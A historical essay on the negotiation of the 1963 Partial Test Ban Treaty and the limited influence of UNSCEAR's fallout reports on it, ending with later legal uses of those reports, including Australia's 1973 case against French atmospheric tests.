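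The two sides disagreed about how many inspections the United States had said it would accept. In December 1962 Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that the American negotiator Arthur Dean had told a Soviet diplomat two to four would be enough. Kennedy replied that Dean had mentioned eight to ten. Khrushchev believed he had met the American terms and was angry when the United States asked for more.

The governments had also failed to agree on how an inspection would work once a team arrived, so a compromise between seven inspections and three was harder than it looks in hindsight. Schmalberger suspects that arguments about verification sometimes hid a lack of political will, and there is evidence for this on the American side. In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that the United States could keep its lead only through an energetic test programme "in all environments", an objection that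 no number of inspections would have met.

### The first offers of a partial ban

Atmospheric tests did not raise these problems, because their debris drifts across borders and other countries can collect it. A treaty that left out underground tests could therefore work without inspectors on Soviet soil.

McCone proposed such a treaty inside the American government in January 1959. He wanted his agency to keep testing underground, at least until the verification questions were settled, and was not trying to protect anyone from fallout. Dulles told him the idea was politically impossible, since it would let the Soviets break off the talks and leave the United States with all the blame. Macmillan also disliked it, because he thought permitting any tests would leave a loophole for other countries that wanted the bomb.

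The deadlock over the veto changed their minds. On 13 April 1959 Eisenhower, with Macmillan's support, offered a ban on tests in the atmosphere up to a height of 50 km, to be extended as governments solved the problems of control. The ban stopped at 50 km because ways to detect higher explosions were still being studied. Khrushchev rejected the offer and insisted on a complete ban.

In February 1960 the Americans made a new proposal to ban tests in the atmosphere, in the sea, and in space as far up as instruments could monitor, along with all underground explosions that produced a tremor above magnitude 4.75, which they then thought corresponded to about 15 kilotons in hard rock. The Soviet government accepted the threshold on condition that all three powers also stop smaller underground tests for a time. That left the number of inspections and the length of the pause to be settled at a summit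 in Paris in May. On 1 May the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane over its territory, and the summit collapsed.

No one can know whether the leaders would have agreed in Paris. The gap between 20 inspections and three remained for years, even in better political conditions than those of May 1960, so an early treaty was probably further off than it seemed.

### The tests of 1961 and 1962

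The moratorium lasted more than a year after the summit, although neither side was bound by it. Eisenhower had announced at the end of 1959 that the United States was free to resume testing but would give notice first. The Soviet government had promised not to be the first to resume.

On 30 August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume nuclear testing, breaking its promise to observe the moratorium. Britain and the United States had made new proposals in Geneva two days earlier. Soviet tests began on 1 September, and on 3 September Kennedy and Macmillan offered to ban atmospheric tests without any international control. The Soviet Union rejected the offer and kept testing. The United States resumed underground tests in mid-September and atmospheric tests the following spring.

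Soviet diplomats now argued that governments could solve the problem of nuclear tests only as part of general and complete disarmament. Semyon Tsarapkin made this argument to the First Committee that autumn, according to the United Nations record. The Western powers had held a similar position in the 1950s and given it up in 1959, although Moscow had been the first of the three powers to propose a separate test ban.

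On 27 October 1961 the General Assembly appealed to the Soviet Union not to carry out a planned 50-megaton test. Three days later the Soviet Union exploded the largest nuclear weapon ever tested. Schmalberger gives the yield as 57 megatons, though later Russian accounts put it at 50. Either figure is more than three times the yield of Castle Bravo.

Burr and Montford count more than 200 weapons tests by the United States and the Soviet Union in 1961 and 1962, and 231 atmospheric tests by those two countries and Britain in the six years from 1953 to 1958. The later total includes underground tests, so the two numbers are not quite comparable. The bombs tested in 1961 and 1962, particularly the Soviet ones, were very large. UNSCEAR later estimated that those two years account for more than half the explosive power of all atmospheric tests ever carried out.

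Kennedy defended the planned American tests in a television address on 2 March 1962. He said the radiation exposure from their fallout would be less than one-fiftieth of the difference in natural radiation between one part of the United States and another. He also regretted that the tests might put even one more person's health at risk.

### How much the fallout rose

Most of the new debris went into the stratosphere, so fallout on the ground did not peak until 1963, when none of the three powers was testing in the open air. It then declined quickly. Carbon-14, however, stays in the air as carbon dioxide, and by the mid-1960s the atmosphere of the northern hemisphere contained nearly twice as much of it as before the tests.

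In 1963 the Federal Radiation Council expected fallout levels in the United States to be substantially higher than in 1962 if rainfall was normal. It estimated that all past tests would give Americans a whole-body dose of 110 mrem over 30 years. UNSCEAR's 1958 figure for the 30-year dose to the gonads was 10 mrem.

The two numbers are not exactly comparable, because the council's estimate was for one country in the band of heaviest fallout and UNSCEAR's excluded tropospheric fallout. Even so, most of the elevenfold difference must come from the later tests. The UN working paper of 1958 had estimated a gonad dose of 57 to 97 mrem if testing continued until 1988. Americans had passed the top of that range 25 years early, despite a moratorium of almost three years.

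The council still thought the levels far too low to cause concern or justify countermeasures. It estimated the dose from fallout at about one-thirtieth of the dose from natural sources. However, Burr and Montford cite an American government study, completed in 2001, which tentatively concluded that fallout from the tests may have caused more than 11,000 cancer deaths in the United States.

### UNSCEAR's second report

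UNSCEAR's fifteen members began a three-week session in New York on 5 March 1962, three days after Kennedy's address, to finish their second comprehensive report. The UN press caption *Scientific Committee on Atomic Radiation opens Session* (1962) describes a main text with technical annexes on the physics and biology. The 1961 Soviet series was over when the members met, but neither the American atmospheric tests nor the second Soviet series had begun, so they could not measure fallout from the 1962 tests.

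UNSCEAR's *Report of the United Nations Scientific Committee* (document A/5216) is dated August 1962. At 442 pages, it is almost twice as long as the first report. A summary of the report, *The Effects of Ionising Radiations on Human Populations*, lists separate sections on strontium-90 in bone, caesium-137 in people and their food, short-lived isotopes, and carbon-14 from tests.

The committee also adopted the dose commitment, a measure that had appeared only in the working paper in 1958. It relied more on comparing the dose from fallout with the dose from natural radiation, because it did not think the evidence could support firm estimates of the number of future victims.

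The new data on slow exposure made the 1958 genetic estimates look too high, but biologists had also discovered that Down's syndrome and several other conditions come from abnormal numbers of chromosomes, which those estimates had hardly considered. The committee still thought it prudent to assume that any dose might do some genetic harm.

UNSCEAR stated its conclusion on testing more plainly in 1962 than in 1958, when it had listed an end to contamination by nuclear explosions alongside the avoidance of unnecessary X-rays. It now wrote that a "final cessation of nuclear tests" would benefit present and future generations, because there were no effective measures to prevent the harm from worldwide contamination.

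This sentence is only about tests, and the reason it gives does not apply to X-rays. In 1962, after a pause that had ended with the heaviest testing in history, "final" clearly meant a permanent stop. The committee had moved towards the language of the Soviet draft that ten members had voted down in 1958, but it still only described a benefit and did not adopt the draft's demand that governments act.

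The committee's reasoning was about worldwide contamination, but the "final cessation" in its new wording also covered sealed underground tests, which add nothing to that contamination. The treaty that the three powers signed a year later banned the tests that caused the contamination but allowed testing to continue underground.

### Two draft treaties and a missile crisis

In March 1962 the test ban talks moved to a new disarmament conference in Geneva, the Eighteen-Nation Committee, which included eight countries outside both alliances. That spring the eight suggested a commission of scientists to examine data on suspicious events. A government could invite the commission to visit the site. Because the proposal used the word "invite", both sides could read it as support for their own view of inspections.

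On 27 August the Americans and the British submitted two draft treaties and offered the Soviet Union a choice. One banned all tests and provided for inspections. The other banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, and required no international verification. Unlike Eisenhower's 1959 offer, this second draft was not limited to tests below an altitude of 50 km, and it was a complete text, ready for negotiation.

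The Soviet government refused both, the first because it required inspections and the second because it allowed underground tests to continue. Other governments were losing patience. According to the United Nations, Burma's delegate, Barrington, told the First Committee that autumn that the nuclear powers kept testing while admitting that this was madness. Malaya's delegate said that ending tests would halt the build-up of fallout and slow the arms race.

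In October the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba, and for some days the two powers were close to nuclear war. Afterwards both leaders were more interested in an agreement, and Khrushchev renewed his offer of two or three inspections. But by the spring of 1963 the talks had stalled again over the number of inspections.

The Senate then helped shift attention from a complete ban to a partial one. On 27 May, Hubert Humphrey and Thomas Dodd, both Democrats, and 32 other senators introduced a resolution urging the government to again offer the Soviet Union a ban on tests that contaminated the atmosphere or the oceans. It also urged the government not to be the first to carry out such tests while it pursued an agreement. Dodd had been a prominent critic of a complete ban, so his support suggested that a partial treaty might win over senators who would never trust a complete one.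 But the 34 sponsors were only about half the number needed for ratification.

In a speech at American University in Washington on 10 June, Kennedy promised that the United States would not resume atmospheric tests as long as other states did not do so. He also announced that the three powers would hold high-level talks in Moscow. Khrushchev called it the "best speech by any president since Roosevelt". On 2 July, speaking in East Berlin, Khrushchev accepted a ban that did not cover underground tests, which he had been rejecting since 1959.

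### Ten days in Moscow

The talks opened on 15 July. Averell Harriman led the American delegation and Lord Hailsham the British one. The delegations spent little time on a complete ban. A partial ban needed no inspectors, so they no longer had to settle the question of inspection, which had occupied negotiators for almost five years.

Khrushchev also wanted a non-aggression pact between the two alliances. Harriman and Hailsham responded politely but kept the talks to the test ban. The Americans wanted to exempt explosions for peaceful purposes, such as digging canals, but gave this up. In return, they obtained a clause allowing any party to withdraw on three months' notice if extraordinary events endangered its supreme interests.

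The negotiators were all thinking about China, which was working on its own bomb. A Chinese delegation under Deng Xiaoping was in Moscow at about the same time, attacking Soviet policy. Kennedy had told Harriman to find out whether the Soviet Union might act jointly with the United States against the Chinese programme. Khrushchev did not respond to Harriman's hints, and said that the Chinese would be more restrained once they had nuclear weapons. Harriman thought Khrushchev wanted the treaty partly to isolate China as the one country that refused to cooperate, though France ended up refusing too.

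The negotiators initialled the text on 25 July, and the three foreign ministers signed it on 5 August.

### What the treaty prohibits

The preamble of the *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water* begins with a more distant goal, general and complete disarmament under strict international control. The three governments then state that they seek to end "all test explosions of nuclear weapons for all time", are determined to keep negotiating to achieve this, and want to stop the contamination of the human environment by radioactive substances. The preamble mentions no particular dose, disease or scientific report.

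In Article I, each party promises not to carry out "any nuclear weapon test explosion, or any other nuclear explosion", and to stop anyone else from doing so, wherever it has jurisdiction or control. The words "any other nuclear explosion" cover peaceful explosions, which no one could reliably distinguish from weapon tests. On their own, these words might also seem to cover the use of nuclear weapons in war, but the American government assured the Senate that the treaty did not prohibit it.

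Subparagraph (a) lists the places where explosions are forbidden:

- the atmosphere
- beyond the atmosphere, including outer space
- under water, including territorial waters and the high seas

The drafters named outer space and the high seas because no state has jurisdiction there, and a government might otherwise have claimed that the ban did not apply there. They also did not have to define where the atmosphere ends, because the ban applies both within it and beyond it.

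Subparagraph (b) covers every other environment, which in practice means underground. It forbids any explosion there that "causes radioactive debris to be present outside the territorial limits" of the country responsible. A sealed test is lawful, and so is one that leaks, as long as the debris stays inside the country. The clause therefore gives no protection to people who live downwind within that country. Schmalberger points out that the rule favours states with large territories, because a leak that breaks the treaty at a small country's test site might comply with it in the middle of Siberia or Nevada.

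The subparagraph sets no minimum amount of debris, and the treaty creates no organisation to measure it or to decide whether a government has broken the rule, so each party has to depend on its own instruments. The text also states that allowing underground tests does not rule out a later ban on all of them. In a second paragraph, the parties agree not to encourage or take part in forbidden tests by anyone else.

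### Kennedy's case and the Senate vote

Kennedy explained the treaty to the public on television on 26 July, the day after it was initialled. He argued that it could reduce tension, free the world from the dangers of fallout, help prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, and limit the arms race in ways that made the United States safer.

On fallout, Kennedy granted that the number of children and grandchildren with cancer in their bones, leukaemia in their blood or poison in their lungs might seem small to some people compared with natural hazards. But "this is not a natural health hazard", he said, "and it is not a statistical issue." He argued that the loss of even one life, or the malformation of even one baby born long afterwards, should concern everyone.

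Sixteen months earlier Kennedy had used natural radiation to reassure the public about his own tests. Now he rejected the comparison on much the same grounds as Krishna Menon had in 1955. His two speeches don't contradict each other on the facts, and in both he expressed concern about even a single victim. But in 1962 he thought the country's security required the tests, and in 1963 he thought the treaty served it better. Once he no longer had to defend the risk, he could call it unacceptable. He gave no estimate of the number of victims, so his argument did not depend on the disputed figures.

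Opponents in the Senate hearings were more interested in weapons than in fallout. Edward Teller, the physicist who had done most to promote the hydrogen bomb, attacked the treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff could have defeated it by joining him, but they supported it on four conditions: a vigorous programme of underground tests, strong weapons laboratories, readiness to resume atmospheric testing at short notice, and better means of detecting violations. Kennedy accepted all four, and so committed the United States to continue testing. Burr and Montford think the treaty made underground tests routine and so helped the two powers to develop their arsenals.

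The Senate approved the treaty on 24 September 1963 by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than the two-thirds majority it needed. The treaty came into force on 10 October.

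## How much the report shaped the treaty

The evidence suggests that the committee's first report had only a small direct effect on the treaty, which came into force more than five years later, in October 1963. Public concern about fallout had a much larger effect, but it was already strong before the report came out. The committee had concluded that ending contamination by nuclear explosions would benefit health, and the three powers agreed in the treaty to stop causing most of it, but that similarity alone doesn't show that the report influenced the treaty.

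Any of these would be evidence of direct influence:

- officials cited the report when they discussed in private whether to stop testing
- a government changed its position after publication, for reasons connected with the report
- the drafters of the treaty took over the committee's wording
- negotiators relied on the report in the talks

The report could also have influenced the treaty indirectly, by adding to public pressure on governments. That influence is harder to trace, because leaders who worry about world opinion rarely write down what formed it. The report's absence from government papers is therefore evidence against its influence only where one would expect officials to mention it.

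### The American decisions of 1958

Jacobson and Stein describe how both sides began to change their positions at disarmament talks in London in 1957, a year before the report. On 14 June the Soviet Union offered to accept international control posts on its territory, which it had always called unnecessary. On 2 July the Western governments said they could accept a temporary pause in testing, although they later tied it to a package of other measures.

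In January 1958 Eisenhower approved a technical study of a test halt. The President's Science Advisory Committee (1958), a group of scientists he had recently brought into the White House, delivered it on 28 March. The physicist Hans Bethe led the working group, whose other members came from the weapons laboratories, the armed forces, the Atomic Energy Commission and the CIA. They had to work out what the United States and the Soviet Union would each lose by stopping, and whether anyone could monitor a halt. They thought about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, plus mobile inspection teams and some overflights, would make it very risky to cheat with anything but small explosions.

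The study has no section on health. This is weak evidence about the UN report's influence, because the report came out more than four months later and the working group had excluded the question of whether the tests should stop. The study is better evidence that, before deciding, the government wanted to know how a halt would affect the arms race and whether it could detect violations.

Fallout did come into the study as a possible reason to continue testing. The section on what the two countries would lose covers "clean" weapons, which were meant to produce little fallout and needed more tests to develop. Three scientists from the Livermore weapons laboratory, including Edward Teller, had described such weapons to Eisenhower in June 1957. Jacobson and Stein noticed that he spoke a little more cautiously about a test ban at his next news conference.

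Eisenhower's offer of 22 August 1958 is a better case for judging the report's influence, because by then his officials could have read it, and the State Department had already seen a draft. The American mission's telegram about that draft is the clearest evidence of how the government received the report, but the diplomats were worried about how the public would react and did not treat the report as a reason to stop testing.

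Burr and Montford link the August decision to the report on detection, which they think was positive enough to make a moratorium easier to accept. They do not mention the UN committee in their account of the decision. Jacobson and Stein interviewed Eisenhower and all three science advisers involved in the test ban talks, but their book has more than 500 pages and its index lists only two for the committee. One is about the committee's creation, and the other is about whether weather stations could help monitor tests.

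These omissions are stronger evidence than the one in the March study. If the fallout report had settled the argument in Washington, at least one of the people involved would probably have said so. The omissions don't rule out a smaller effect, though. Both books are mainly about security and inspection, so there was less reason to look for one in writing them. Eisenhower also cared a great deal about how other countries saw the tests. In May 1954 he had complained to the National Security Council that "everybody seems to think that we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". According to Jacobson and Stein, in early 1958 American officials wrote his letters to Soviet leaders mainly with public opinion in mind. A UN report that drew headlines about the health benefits of stopping tests could have added to that concern in August, although no document yet shows that it did.

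The advisers who argued for a ban were also better qualified to judge the other report. Of the eighteen original members of the President's Science Advisory Committee, eleven were physicists and only two worked in the life sciences. They could check the seismic calculations themselves, but most had no special knowledge of leukaemia or mutations.

### London and Moscow

In Britain, members of parliament had been asking for a ban since the Bravo accident. In March 1954, 104 Labour members signed a motion for the United Nations to proclaim one. The government had its own health assessment from the Medical Research Council two years before the UN report. Jacobson and Stein attribute Harold Macmillan's persistence to a deep horror of nuclear war. He thought a treaty had been within reach in 1960, and he told Kennedy that the failure "was all the fault of the American 'big hole' obsession", meaning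 the fear of secret tests in underground caverns.

The Soviet Union made the most public use of the UN report, in Valerian Zorin's speech of December 1958. But it had been calling for a halt to testing since 1955 and had announced its own halt before the committee finished the report, so Zorin was using the report to support an existing position. When his government proposed a treaty in Geneva, it relied on the detection experts. The report did not keep the Soviet Union from testing again in autumn 1958 or in 1961.

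Soviet scientists may have had more influence than these public statements suggest. The historian Toshihiro Higuchi, in *Political Fallout*, describes a coalition of physicists and geneticists who helped the Soviet campaign for a test ban. They were also fighting Lysenkoism, an officially backed doctrine that rejected modern genetics, so an international report on inherited harm from radiation was useful to them at home. Their influence on Soviet leaders is harder to establish. Jacobson and Stein treated the domestic pressures on those leaders as beyond the scope of their 1966 study.

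### The phrase in the preamble

The governments that signed the *Treaty banning nuclear weapon tests* declared that they wanted "to put an end to the contamination of man's environment by radioactive substances". The committee had used similar language in 1958, when it listed "the cessation of contamination of the environment by explosions of nuclear weapons" among the steps that would benefit health.

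The wording of the report and the treaty is not close enough to show borrowing. The committee named the cause of the contamination, while the treaty's drafters named the contaminating material. "Contamination" and "environment" were also in common use. UN delegates described the committee's task as collating information about radiation's effects on "man and his environment", so the drafters could have taken "man's environment" from general UN language. The American senators who called for a partial ban in May 1963 had also written of contamination.

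To prove borrowing, a historian would have to trace the phrase back through the drafts, including the Western draft of August 1962, to someone who took it from the committee. The preamble also says that the three governments sought "the discontinuance of all test explosions". The word "discontinuance" is easier to trace, because it was the compromise word in the name of the Geneva talks and so probably came from the diplomats.

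Whatever its origin, the phrase shows that the governments wanted to present the treaty as a measure against pollution as well as the arms race. Higuchi argues that the treaty began as an arms control proposal and became a "dual-purpose initiative". But the statement about contamination is the last of the aims in the preamble, after general disarmament and an end to all tests.

### Why leaders wanted a ban

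Jacobson and Stein thought it was impossible to weigh the influences on American policy exactly, but they considered public opposition to testing one of the most important. People opposed the tests for several reasons, including pacifism, fear of the weapons themselves, and anger that the only nuclear attacks had been on a non-white population. Jacobson and Stein thought fallout was probably the main reason the opposition became so broad.

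That opposition reached a high point in 1957, the year before the UN report, so the protests that year could not have been a reaction to the committee's conclusions. In an appeal broadcast in fifty countries that April, Albert Schweitzer, the medical missionary and Nobel laureate, called on the public to demand an end to the tests. The same month, eighteen leading West German physicists declared that they would not help build or test nuclear weapons. The West German parliament asked the three powers to suspend testing while they negotiated. In May and June more than two thousand American scientists signed the petition that Linus Pauling later took to the UN.

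Protest alone did not change policy. During the 1956 election campaign, Adlai Stevenson, the Democratic candidate, suggested that the United States stop testing first and then seek an agreement. Eisenhower replied that this would endanger national security, and he won the election. American testing continued for two more years. The protests did make it harder for a government to appear uninterested in a ban, and it became harder still when the Soviet Union halted its tests in March 1958.

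The national health reports of 1956 also came before the UN report. Higuchi finds that the American and British scientists were similarly reassuring about genetic damage but disagreed strongly about the risk of cancer from strontium-90. Supporters of arms control in both countries then began to demand a halt to testing as a precaution. Higuchi argues that this disagreement did more than any single estimate to link fallout to the test ban.

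Local measurements became more important after 1958. Higuchi describes how scientists and citizens in places such as Minnesota and Wales, who resented official control of the data, tested food and drink themselves. They found unusually contaminated wheat and milk, and officials had to admit that the science behind their assurances was inadequate. In St Louis, scientists and volunteers began the Baby Tooth Survey at the end of 1958, collecting children's milk teeth to measure their strontium-90 content. These surveys came too late to affect Eisenhower's offer but could have influenced opinion before 1963. Parents could learn from them about the food and children in their own town, which they could not do from the committee's worldwide averages.

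By then leaders also had strong reasons for a ban that had nothing to do with health. At a news conference on 21 March 1963, Kennedy said that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s and called this "the greatest possible danger and hazard". He and his advisers were especially worried about China. The Soviet government was more worried about West Germany, which might gain access to nuclear weapons through a proposed NATO force. These fears are better documented as a motive than the UN report is, since they appear in Kennedy's public statements, his officials' discussions and his instructions to Averell Harriman.

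The Cuban crisis gave both leaders another reason to reach an agreement, but it cannot explain why negotiations had already been going on for four years. Jacobson and Stein also point to the military balance. Between the end of 1961 and the end of 1963, the number of American long-range missiles in service rose from 45 to 500, while the Soviet Union had taken the lead in very large bombs. In their view, each government was more confident in its own forces in 1963 than in 1958, and more worried about other countries' weapons.

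Fallout was still an issue in the winter of 1961 to 1962, when Kennedy's officials argued over whether to resume atmospheric testing. According to Jacobson and Stein, the two sides broadly agreed on the science of fallout but disagreed about how much the harm mattered morally. The fallout deeply troubled Kennedy, and he doubted that the tests would bring more than marginal military gains. He approved them anyway because he was persuaded that a second Soviet series might otherwise give Moscow an important advantage. But he limited the American series to necessary tests that could not be done underground, and ordered that fallout be kept to a minimum.

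By 1962, concern about fallout could lead a president to change how he tested nuclear weapons, but not to stop testing while he thought it was important for security.

### Why the ban left out underground tests

The dispute over inspections explains the form of the treaty better than any finding about health. For most of the negotiations, the three powers tried to ban all tests. They settled for a partial ban because they could not agree on inspections, and a government could detect tests in the atmosphere without sending inspectors to another country.

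The two explanations are hard to separate completely, because the debris that exposes people in other countries to radiation also lets governments detect a test. Banning the tests that were easy to detect therefore also meant banning the ones that spread fallout.

Some diplomats used both arguments. On 25 July 1962 Brazil's delegate to the disarmament conference in Geneva suggested concentrating on tests in the atmosphere and in outer space. He said they seemed easier to control and were "the most dangerous, actually and potentially". By early August all eight non-aligned countries at the conference supported the idea of a partial ban, some more warmly than others. Italy, a member of NATO, joined them on 15 August. The Americans and the British presented their draft treaty for a partial ban on 27 August.

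Brazil deserves only part of the credit for the idea of a partial ban. Eisenhower had offered one in 1959, and some American officials had wanted Kennedy to propose another in early 1962. But the debate shows that countries without nuclear weapons helped make the idea respectable, and that they argued for it partly on health grounds.

The American disarmament agency saw serious disadvantages in a partial treaty that summer. It thought a complete ban would do more to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, and that a partial one would do little to establish the principle of inspection. Burr and Montford report that Kennedy's advisers had similar doubts in 1963. The advisers were not sure the treaty would prevent proliferation, because a country could develop a bomb through underground tests, but they "believed it was worth a try".

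Given these doubts, fallout mattered more to the final bargain than to the general wish for a ban. The partial treaty was a poor substitute for a complete one as a way to end the arms race or keep other countries from getting the bomb, but it was almost as good for reducing fallout. Leaders who had failed to get a complete ban could still offer the public an end to the contamination that had alarmed it.

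Underground testing meant that the military would give up less under that offer. Higuchi points out that American opponents of arms control had developed the technique to contain fallout without giving up tests. He argues that this, together with the public's loss of trust in official assurances, helped lead the United States and Britain to seek an atmospheric ban. On this view, concern about fallout helped produce the treaty partly because it encouraged weapon designers to find a way to continue testing. Soviet scientists later developed underground methods too.

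Higuchi gives fallout and the UN committee a larger role than the other historians do. Using English, Russian and Japanese sources, he argues that a changed understanding of the hazard affected the decisions that led to the moratorium. Besides the committee's work, that understanding came from Japanese discoveries of contaminated rice, the work of Soviet scientists and moral arguments by intellectuals in many countries. His argument gives good reason to take fallout seriously as a cause, but it does not show that the treaty depended on the report of August 1958.

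### If there had been no UN report

Eisenhower would probably have made his offer that August even if the committee had never published its report. The Soviet halt would have put him under the same pressure, and the detection experts would still have told him that a control system was feasible.

Critics of testing would also have had other estimates to quote. In September 1957 a panel of the Federation of American Scientists estimated deaths from leukaemia and bone cancer, assuming that there was no threshold below which radiation was harmless. It expected about 1,000 deaths a year worldwide by 1970 from past tests, and about 5,000 a year by 2000 if testing continued at the same rate. The UN working paper of 1958 gave between 820 and 4,920 cases of leukaemia for each further year of tests. If testing went on long enough, the number of cases per year would approach the number caused by each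 year of tests, so the two estimates are roughly comparable. The panel warned that its estimate could be several times too high or too low.

The American scientists also knew that diet affected how much strontium-90 people accumulated. They thought that people who got their calcium mainly from vegetables would accumulate about twice the average amount, and that those living on crops from very poor soil could accumulate far more. They did not have the committee's estimate for whole populations that lived on rice. Japanese scientists would probably have published their measurements even if there had been no report, but without the agreement of colleagues from the three testing powers.

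Without the report, the debate would have lacked figures that scientists from both blocs had accepted. Before August 1958, a government could dismiss an unwelcome estimate as American, Soviet or Japanese. Afterwards, India and Sweden could cite the report's figures, and the testing powers could not easily disown its statement that ending the contamination would be good for health.

The committee may also have helped governments delay a decision. Higuchi argues that the United States and Britain sponsored it to keep fallout separate from the question of a test ban. In 1957 its unfinished report served as a reason to postpone a scientific conference. The committee gave critics' figures more authority but also gave governments another reason to wait, and it is hard to say which effect was larger.

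The report is even less likely to have determined the outcome in 1963, and the negotiators could have reached the same treaty without it. By then the most recent fallout came from tests conducted after the report, and the negotiators' main difficulty was inspections.

The treaty is much harder to imagine without public concern about fallout. Governments could still have detected atmospheric tests, and the two powers would still have wanted to restrain China and West Germany. But a treaty that let them keep testing underground would have offered the public much less, and Kennedy could not have presented it as a way to free the world from the dangers of fallout.

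## Later use of the committee's findings in law and diplomacy

France and China never signed the 1963 treaty, and both tested nuclear weapons in the atmosphere after it. Lawyers and governments who wanted to stop them turned to UNSCEAR's reports for evidence of harm. The committee had never declared the tests wrong, so those who cited it had to argue that themselves, and they did so in several ways.

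### The lawyers' conclusions of 1964

Jawaharlal Nehru raised the legal question in April 1957, when he opened the first session of what became the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee. This advisory body of legal experts from Asian and, later, African governments took up nuclear tests in 1960 at India's suggestion. It adopted its conclusions unanimously in Cairo in early 1964.

A 1962 draft sets out the reasoning. In many legal systems, someone who keeps a dangerous thing on his land is liable if it escapes and does damage, even if he was not careless. English judges laid down this rule in the 1860s, and the draft cites similar ones in the civil law of India and Japan. It proposes applying the same rule to states, so that a government may do as it likes on its own territory but is liable for what escapes to its neighbours.

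A claimant normally has to prove that he has suffered damage and that the defendant caused it, which is difficult with fallout because nobody could identify the individual victims. The draft avoided this problem by making a testing state liable on the basis of general scientific evidence, without proof of actual damage.

Japan objected, although it had fallout victims of its own. Its delegation thought a claimant should still have to prove the damage, and that requiring the testing state to disprove it would extend strict liability much too far. It was willing to count any medically predictable illness as damage, and thought the law ought to include inherited harm too if science could show it was highly probable. The final conclusions keep absolute liability but leave out the clause about proof.

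The lawyers concluded that a test explosion "constitutes an international wrong" because of its harmful effects, and that even a test inside a country's own borders may be an abuse of its rights. They also concluded that tests on the high seas violate the freedom of navigation and that tests in trust territories violate the UN Charter. They gave no opinion on underground explosions because they lacked evidence that these did harm. They acknowledged that the treaty signed seven months earlier had considerably affected the outcome of their work.

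The lawyers based all this on a finding that every test above ground causes widespread damage "or is capable of" causing it. UNSCEAR's 1958 findings, which they reprinted, support the claim that tests can cause such damage better than the claim that they do, since the committee had called its estimates of harm tentative. The extracts also stop at paragraph 52 of the last chapter, two paragraphs before the conclusion about ending contamination. The lawyers did not need that conclusion, because they could already use the law of liability to argue from harm to wrongdoing.

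### Fallout after 1963

In its 2008 report, UNSCEAR estimated that the average person's yearly dose from fallout peaked at 0.11 millisievert (11 mrem) in 1963 and had since fallen by about 95 per cent, to about 0.005 millisievert (0.5 mrem).

The treaty was only partly responsible for the decline in fallout. The three powers had finished their atmospheric tests by the end of 1962, and fallout then decreased because the debris left the stratosphere and the shorter-lived isotopes decayed. But unlike the moratorium, the treaty lasted, and none of the three resumed atmospheric testing.

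China exploded its first bomb in October 1964 and tested in the atmosphere until 1980. France moved its open-air tests from the Sahara to the Pacific in 1966 and continued them until 1974. According to UNSCEAR's 2000 report, the Chinese and French atmospheric tests had a combined yield of about 31 megatons, or 7 per cent of the 440 megatons that all countries exploded in the atmosphere. Their share of the worldwide dose was therefore small. The French tests made more difference to people in the southern hemisphere, where earlier fallout had been lighter.

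The other powers moved their tests underground. UNSCEAR counted 543 atmospheric tests and 1,876 underground ones, most of them American or Soviet, though the underground tests had only about a fifth of the total explosive yield of the atmospheric tests.

### The Stockholm resolution

In June 1972 governments met in Stockholm for the United Nations Conference on the Human Environment, the first large UN conference on the environment. *Nuclear weapons tests*, a short resolution they adopted there, condemned such tests, "especially those carried out in the atmosphere", and called on states planning any to abandon them. In it, the governments stated that they had taken UNSCEAR's reports into account.

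They also added a principle directly relevant to what the committee had left out in 1958. Exposure to radiation, they wrote, should be as low as possible and "should be justified by benefits that would otherwise not be obtained". Doctors already thought about X-rays this way. Applied to bombs, the principle requires the testing government to show a benefit, so its critics no longer have to prove how many people will fall ill.

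The resolution is weak because it is not binding and does not specify who judges the benefit or whose benefit counts. France could reply that its nuclear deterrent justified the tests. An Australian who drank contaminated milk gained nothing from that deterrent, but the resolution does not require that the benefit go to the people exposed.

The conference also adopted a declaration whose Principle 21 makes states responsible for ensuring that activities under their control do not damage the environment of other states. Later that year the General Assembly voted 105 to 4, with 9 abstentions, to call for an end to atmospheric testing in the Pacific or anywhere else.

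### Australia's case against France

On 9 May 1973 Australia sued France at the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, and New Zealand brought its own case. Australia asked the court to rule that further atmospheric tests in the South Pacific would be unlawful. Because a ruling would take years and France was about to test again, Australia also asked for an immediate order to stop the tests.

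That application, the Government of Australia's *Request for the Indication of Interim Measures of Protection* (1973), relied heavily on UNSCEAR. Australia described the committee's reports as objective statements of the scientific facts and pointed out that France had been a member from the start. It said of the 1958 report only that it had identified nuclear explosions as one source of contamination, but quoted at length from the 1962 report, including the sentence on a final end to tests. Australia also noted that by 1966 UNSCEAR was calling tests the main source of worldwide radioactive contamination, a description India had proposed without success in 1958.

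Using UNSCEAR's methods, the Government of Australia estimated the total dose that the French tests from 1966 to 1972 would give the average Australian (a millirad here is about 1 mrem):

- whole body and gonads, 5 to 6 millirad
- bone marrow, 11 to 12 millirad
- bone cells, 14 to 15 millirad
- thyroid, 14 to 18 millirad, but 110 to 125 in children under two

The whole-body dose is about what a person gets from natural sources in three weeks. The children's thyroid dose is much higher because they drink a lot of milk and their thyroids are small, so the iodine-131 delivers its energy to very little tissue.

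Assuming that harm is proportional to dose, the Australian Academy of Science estimated from the doses that the tests already carried out could cause one thyroid cancer and one to four other cancers a year in a country of 13 million people. Mutations might cause one death or disability every ten years in the first generation, and up to 50 to 100 in all later generations. The academy warned that harm might not be proportional to dose, and that nobody was likely to detect the increase in statistics. It added that a powerful bomb combined with exceptional weather could raise the later toll to more than a thousand.

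### France's answer

France refused to appear before the court, which it considered clearly lacked jurisdiction. It had already given its main arguments in a diplomatic note of 7 February 1973, which the judges summarised. Australia's own National Radiation Advisory Committee had reviewed the tests from 1967 to 1972 and concluded each time that the fallout was no danger to Australians. France argued that without proven damage it had broken no rule of international law. It asked Australia to specify any legal limit it thought existed on atomic pollution.

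This reply was strong because UNSCEAR had never set a limit and France had quoted Australian advisers. The Australian government therefore had to explain why it no longer agreed with them.

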